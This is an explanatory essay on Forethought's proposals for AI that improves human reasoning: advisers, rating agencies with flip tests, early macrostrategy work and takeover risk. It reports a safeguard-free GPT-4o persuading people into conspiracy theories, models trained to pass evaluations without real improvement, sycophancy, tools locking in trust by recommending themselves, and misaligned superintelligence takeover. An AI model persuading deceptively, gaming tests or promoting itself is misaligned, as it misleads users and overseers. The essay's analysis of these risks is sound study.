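AI now has a strong record in mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so mathematicians don't need to trust the AI that wrote it. There is no such checker for advice on questions like whether to raise the pension age. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's judgement in philosophy and strategy to lag behind its other skills, partly because developers have few reliable answers to train it on.

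People might also trust AI too much. Across the four studies of conspiracy promotion, participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether into or out of a conspiracy theory. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, trust in AI rose more among people the model had argued into a conspiracy theory than among those it had argued out of one. More trust would therefore increase the harm a deceptive AI adviser could do, as well as the benefit of a good one.

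Political questions with checkable answers would be a better test than mathematics. An AI could forecast, for example, how a higher minimum wage will affect employment or how a new prison policy will affect crime. If its forecasts were equally accurate whichever party's position they supported, voters would have some reason to trust it on similar questions. They would still have to decide how much weight to give jobs, wages and safety.

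### Advice and the "better angel"

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI "chiefs of staff" to become common within a year or two. These agents would run a user's daily life and advise on work and private matters, so their design could affect a great many decisions. They want someone to build an excellent one that helps people follow "the better angels of their nature", meaning their more reflective and enlightened preferences. For example, if a user who has said she wants to spend more time with her children asks her assistant to accept a third evening meeting this week, it would remind her of the children instead of simply accepting, and then do as she decided.

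Users would find it hard to judge such an assistant's influence on them, so MacAskill proposes an independent agency to rate how well AI models help people form correct beliefs and make good decisions. It would test whether a model is accurate, reasons well, recognises when it is making things up and avoids statements that are true but misleading. It would also test whether users understand an issue better after using it. *Design Sketches* adds "flip tests", in which an evaluator might describe a politician's misconduct twice, changing only the politician's party, and see whether the model's verdict changes. Changing the user's stated opinion instead could reveal sycophancy.

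To measure effects on people, the agency could question users before and after a conversation, as the conspiracy researchers did. That works when the agency knows the right answer. On a contested question, it could instead check whether users can explain the best arguments on each side. Developers might also train their models to pass the tests without making them more helpful otherwise, so *Design Sketches* recommends changing the methods from time to time.

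But somebody has to decide which preferences count as enlightened. Rob Wiblin raised this problem in the April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said many people would find it creepy for an AI to weigh their requests against its own plan to improve them. They might accept this from a model whose values they shared, but not from one whose designers had a very different philosophy.

MacAskill replied that the choice is one of degree. A hammer does whatever its owner wants, and at the other extreme an AI might pursue only its own goals. Current models are in between, since they may refuse or push back when a user wants help hiding an affair, even though that is legal. MacAskill would go a little further by giving AI some concern for others and a broad, uncontroversial idea of a good outcome. It could nudge users towards what they would want on reflection, or towards something that clearly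 benefits society and matters little to them. He thinks it would be a mistake for AI to promote a particular moral theory, such as Kantianism.

This only reduces the problem, because the AI still has to guess what its user would want on reflection, and the developer still has to decide what is uncontroversial. A suggestion to eat less meat might seem harmless to one user and preachy to another. MacAskill favours having several AI characters, partly so that people can see how each works in practice. Users could then avoid a model whose values they disliked, but some would choose one that never challenged their views.

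Wiblin also asked whether an AI with no idea of the good might be safer, because it would have no reason to seek power. MacAskill called this "a great argument" but was not sure whether it succeeds. He agreed that manipulation would be easier to recognise as a fault in an AI that was supposed to have no aims. But models learn from text by people who have goals, so an AI without any might pick up a bad one. It might also imitate the kind of person who obeys any order. As a compromise, he suggested that companies use purely obedient AI internally, where a hidden goal could corrupt the next generation of models, and keep it under intense oversight. They would give the public models with more character.

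Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* offers draft rules for AI advisers. Under these rules, an adviser should sometimes point out an important ethical consideration that the user has missed, but openly and without pressure. When the author tried example questions on leading models, the models did this less often than the author wanted.

Openness answers part of Wiblin's objection, because a user can reject a suggestion she can see. But a chief of staff would also influence her by choosing which of her 200 messages to put at the top, and she wouldn't have time to review every such choice. She would have to rely on the developer for those choices, or on an outside body such as MacAskill's rating agency.

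## Why start now: timing, adoption and the speed of reflection

Someone could accept everything MacAskill says about the harms and the tools and still see no reason to build the tools yet, because they think alignment is the only thing worth working on now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, describes this view. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, would take over, and better fact-checking would then help nobody. An aligned one would do what people asked, and they could ask it to repair public debate and design better institutions.

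MacAskill and Moorhouse think many problems are best left until AI is more capable. If AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people can, searching for them by hand today will make a difference only until then. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later. But they think some work on public reasoning has to start early.

### What cannot wait

AI might distort a society's reasoning before anyone can use AI to manage the damage. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a similar danger with coups. A group could seize a country with the help of moderately capable AI and then control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore democracy. Similarly, a public that had learned to distrust all AI might ignore a good AI adviser when one appeared.

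The persuasion experiments support only part of this argument. Models can already change people's opinions, so AI can cause disruption well before superintelligence. But the models that talked people into conspiracy theories could also talk them out again, so some means of repair already exist. The case for acting early therefore depends less on a gap between AI's harmful and helpful abilities than on how long people take to put the helpful uses into practice.

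Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily make this much faster. The people making the biggest decisions will also need background knowledge that they may not have time to acquire once events speed up. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public. They want governments to revise the rules that restrict this, sign confidentiality agreements with AI companies and train staff before they urgently need AI advice. They also suggest agreeing in advance on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, because otherwise each advance might seem too modest to cause alarm.

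Some agreements are possible only while people do not know who will benefit. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but once one of them had won the race to superintelligence, it would have no reason to share. Lukas Finnveden applies the same idea to reasoning in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). People confident in their opinions will expect a new method of finding the truth to support those opinions, so they may be willing to fund it. If they first learn that it contradicts them, they may oppose it. Two rival parties would probably find it easier to agree on a system for rating politicians' honesty before seeing any ratings.

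MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that getting AI help even a few months earlier could be very useful. If technology is advancing at ten times its normal speed, three months bring two and a half years of ordinary progress. An AI adviser that could have improved a treaty is much less useful if it arrives after the signing. People can get this help sooner by collecting specialised data, defining questions clearly and building software that helps models use their abilities. Much of this preparation is cheap, so little would be lost if the intelligence explosion never came.

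### The value of helping with many problems at once

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill uses a model in which the value of the future is the product of how well humanity does on several independent challenges. Suppose there are five challenges and humanity scores 0.6 out of 1 on each. These invented numbers show how different improvements compare:

| Improvement | Calculation | Value of the future |
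|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6⁵ | 0.078 |
| One score rises to 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.6⁴ | 0.091 |
| One score rises to 1 | 1 × 0.6⁴ | 0.130 |
| All five rise to 0.7 | 0.7⁵ | 0.168 |
| All five rise to 0.62 | 0.62⁵ | 0.092 |

A modest improvement on all five challenges more than doubles the value of the future, and does more good than solving one challenge completely. But the improvement on each challenge has to be large enough to do more good than specialised work would. A specialised project might raise the score on a single challenge by 0.1, which is worth about the same as raising all five scores by 0.02.

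MacAskill uses this model to argue for empowering responsible decision-makers. Extending it to reasoning tools is an inference, though a natural one, since he says interventions that help on many dimensions at once are particularly valuable. The tools would help with some problems more than others. Better forecasts might help a government prepare for a pandemic, but they would do little to stop a general who knows exactly what he is doing from staging a coup.

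MacAskill also points out that, strangely, concentrating power can improve humanity's chances in the model. Suppose the chance of fully meeting each of the five challenges is 60%, and failing any one makes the future worthless. If the challenges are independent, humanity has a 7.8% chance of meeting them all. If one decision-maker controls all five and gets either everything right or everything wrong, the chance is 60%. MacAskill still favours distributing power, partly because people who gain it may not act as nobly as they expected to, and may be wrong about who is responsible. A single AI adviser that everyone trusted would raise a similar problem, since its mistakes could affect every challenge at once.

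### Too little reliance or too much

Society could rely too little or too much on AI advice, and MacAskill guesses that too little is more likely. People may distrust AI, and rules on procurement and data privacy may keep it out of government. Even the normal delay in adopting a new technology could be too long. A ministry that takes three years to adopt new software usually loses some efficiency, but during an intelligence explosion it might miss the whole period in which the advice mattered most.

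Leaders may also dislike good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials could already listen to impartial experts, yet they choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. Similarly, Finnveden thinks many forecasting methods are useful, such as putting probabilities on important questions and keeping score, but few professions have adopted them. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because people are used to measuring AI with numbers and will have many other reasons to use it.

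In *How long is the long reflection?*, MacAskill's colleague Stefan Torges (2026) thinks substantial or even complete deference to AI would quickly become normal, because the systems would keep being right and people who deferred sooner would do better than those who held back. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that such reliance could weaken people's critical reasoning.

The evidence does not settle which mistake is more likely. The restrictions on civil servants fit MacAskill's guess, but they were the rules in early 2025 and governments can change them. They also do not show how much officials trust AI once they have access to it. The experiments on persuasion and conspiracy theories show that people often trust AI when they should not, but the participants were members of the public talking to a chatbot, whereas MacAskill is mainly worried about the most important decisions.

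A society could easily restrict AI too much and also trust it too much. Rules might stop a minister's staff from showing a draft treaty to the best available model, while the minister asks a flattering chatbot about it at home. Lifting those rules would help the staff, but it could make things worse if they trusted the model as uncritically as the minister trusts the chatbot. Officials would therefore need ways to test AI advice as well as permission to use it.

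### Automated macrostrategy

Macrostrategy is research on the largest questions about humanity's long-run prospects and what to do about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI to do this research as early as possible. AI could design rights and institutions for digital beings or identify the risks of emerging technologies. It might come up with surprising new ideas like acausal trade, the theory that agents who cannot communicate might still cooperate by reasoning about each other's choices.

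Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* estimates that preparation could bring useful AI macrostrategy forward by three to six months. People would create training data and benchmarks (standard tests of a model's ability), and build software that helps models work through long strategic questions. The AIs doing this research would need something better than journals and peer review to build on one another's work, and human managers would need practice in directing them. The project would also need to spend well over $100 million on computing power to run the models. It might have to reserve that power and early access to the best models in advance.

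MacAskill thinks this would be a good use of philanthropic money, because donors who now pay human researchers should be even more willing to pay for cheaper, better AI. He discussed it again with his colleague Mia Taylor in Forethought's podcast *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026).

It is hard to train AI models to have good philosophical and strategic judgement. A developer can reward a model for code that passes its tests, but no test can show whether a government has given digital beings the right set of legal protections. Developers often train models on ratings from people, but few people are good at macrostrategy, so their ratings may be poor. Training data also contains few examples of great strategic thinking.

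Oesterheld and colleagues built a dataset of thoughtful people's ratings of conceptual arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to it, but think useful training would probably require dozens of times more ratings. They suggest recruiting graduate students in fields such as philosophy. Benchmarks should distinguish good reasoning from flattery and from a habit of avoiding taboo conclusions.

More ratings would not help if the raters rewarded the wrong thing. *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that conceptual explanations can satisfy people without making anything clearer, and that people are bad at telling the difference. A model trained to please them could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. One way to reduce this problem, proposed by Finnveden, is to find out which kinds of argument lead to accurate predictions about the next year, then favour those kinds on questions about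 the distant future. This would help with predictions, but not with deciding what is worth wanting.

The March 2026 project list is ordered roughly by its authors' enthusiasm. Evaluating AI character comes first, automated macrostrategy second and tools for collective epistemics fifth, though some of the authors' colleagues disagree with the order. Automated macrostrategy and tools for collective epistemics also depend on each other, because research by AI will not improve decisions if nobody trusts it. The list therefore includes asking decision-makers for informal commitments to use the findings of such research.

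### Work that later AI could replace

Early tools might soon be redundant. Finnveden expects much work that improves AI's reasoning in the short run to stop mattering after a couple of years, for two reasons. First, methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge, which AI researchers call the "bitter lesson". A team might spend a year writing detailed forecasting instructions for a model, and the next model might forecast better without them. Second, companies have huge incentives to improve AI agents and will spend far more on them than a nonprofit can.

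AI's growing role in research makes this objection stronger. According to *AI for AI for Epistemics*, anyone with enough computing power will eventually be able to build strong tools quickly. The harder problems will be paying for that computing power, getting people to trust the right tools, and judging quality on questions with no clear answer.

Some early work would still be useful. Finnveden favours benchmarks, which can guide developers for years. He also favours systems that write forecasting questions and check the answers automatically, since these become more useful as computing power grows. He would also like developers to train models only on text from before a certain date, so that researchers could ask them about later events and learn which methods work for long-range forecasting. Developers have to plan this before a large training run begins, and it is surprisingly hard to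 make sure old web pages contain no later information.

Data about human judgement also takes time to collect. A research group that wants to automate its work could start recording its internal discussions now, but it cannot record last year's. Trust takes time to build too. The council of the town with the suspect tap water might replace its forecasting software every year, but it would keep its record of past forecasts and what it had learned about when to believe them.

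Starting early also carries a risk, which *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls trust lock-in. A mediocre or biased tool could become popular before better ones exist, then keep its users by recommending itself over its rivals. Forethought replies that some tool will come first anyway, so people who worry about this should not leave the work to others. That is a good reason to build tools that outsiders can inspect, but a weaker reason to rush, because even a careful developer can release a poor tool that is hard to replace.

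The case for early work also varies by tool. Companies probably already want better forecasts, and a forecasting tool can earn trust through its track record, so early funding may add little beyond better data. The case is stronger for tools that track misinformation. Building them currently takes editorial judgement, and responsible organisations tend to have more of it. Once AI can supply that judgement, anyone with enough computing power could build a convincing tool, whatever their motives.

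### The risk of AI takeover

People who think an AI takeover is very likely have a different reason to put preventing it ahead of this work. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill concedes that his main arguments may look very weak to them. He replies that some people with much higher estimates of the risk than his agree, to varying degrees, that work beyond AI safety and biological risks is important. Their agreement shows that the two views are compatible, but it is not an argument against putting takeover prevention first.

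Finnveden has a better reply. He thinks most of the risk of takeover comes from avoidable errors, because hardly anyone in power wants it but many underestimate the danger. His own estimate of the risk would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. If he is right, better reasoning is one way to prevent a takeover. But this applies mainly to tools that help governments and AI companies judge the danger, and much less to tools that rate television pundits.

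Time may also be too short. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. On that schedule, a tool that needs five years to earn the public's trust would come too late, but one that helps officials decide this winter whether to support a pause could still matter. A pause would also give the slower projects more time.

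MacAskill thinks the newer fields are more neglected than AI safety, where some technical researchers can start on around $1 million a year including shares. But he also thinks few organisations in these fields are ready to employ people. He does not want everyone to change jobs at once, and for now he expects most people to work on other things and be ready to switch.

### The speed of reflection

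Even excellent advice may not help people decide faster what they value. Torges recalls that in 2018 MacAskill imagined the long reflection as perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview suggested a million years. By 2026, in Forethought's essay on viatopia, MacAskill thought superintelligence might make the reflection short.

Torges argues that this conflates two processes, which he calls learning and becoming. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs, and AI could speed it up enormously. People would still need time to understand what AI had discovered, unless they deferred to it. Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides, and Torges thinks much of this has to happen at human speed.

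Suppose a man wants revenge on a former business partner. An AI simulates him thousands of times and predicts that, after enough reflection, he would give up his anger. He has learned something about himself, but he is still angry. A simulation that used a different method of reflection might predict that he would stay angry. The AI can't tell him which method should count, because on Torges's view that is also a choice about values. Even if he lets an AI decide for him, he has to choose between one that follows his present values and one that follows the values he might come to hold.

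Torges's argument is weaker if there are moral facts, because AI could help people discover them. He accepts this but replies that people would still have to care about the facts, some of which might seem alien or abhorrent at first. MacAskill's remark that people often accept a moral argument without acting on it supports this reply.

But some values do change quickly when people learn new facts. A shopper might stop buying certain eggs the day she finds out how the hens live. MacAskill claims only that reflection might be short, and viatopia does not require everyone to finish it. People whose values had not changed could still trade and compromise with one another. How much AI can speed up reflection depends on how many moral disagreements would remain if everyone knew the facts.

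If Torges is right, the case for starting early is stronger, because a society that puts off reflection cannot catch up by buying more computing power. He thinks AI can best help people change by acting as a mentor, coach or friend, which is closer to MacAskill's "better angel" assistant than to a forecasting platform. Users would also need time to learn whether such an assistant's influence was good for them.
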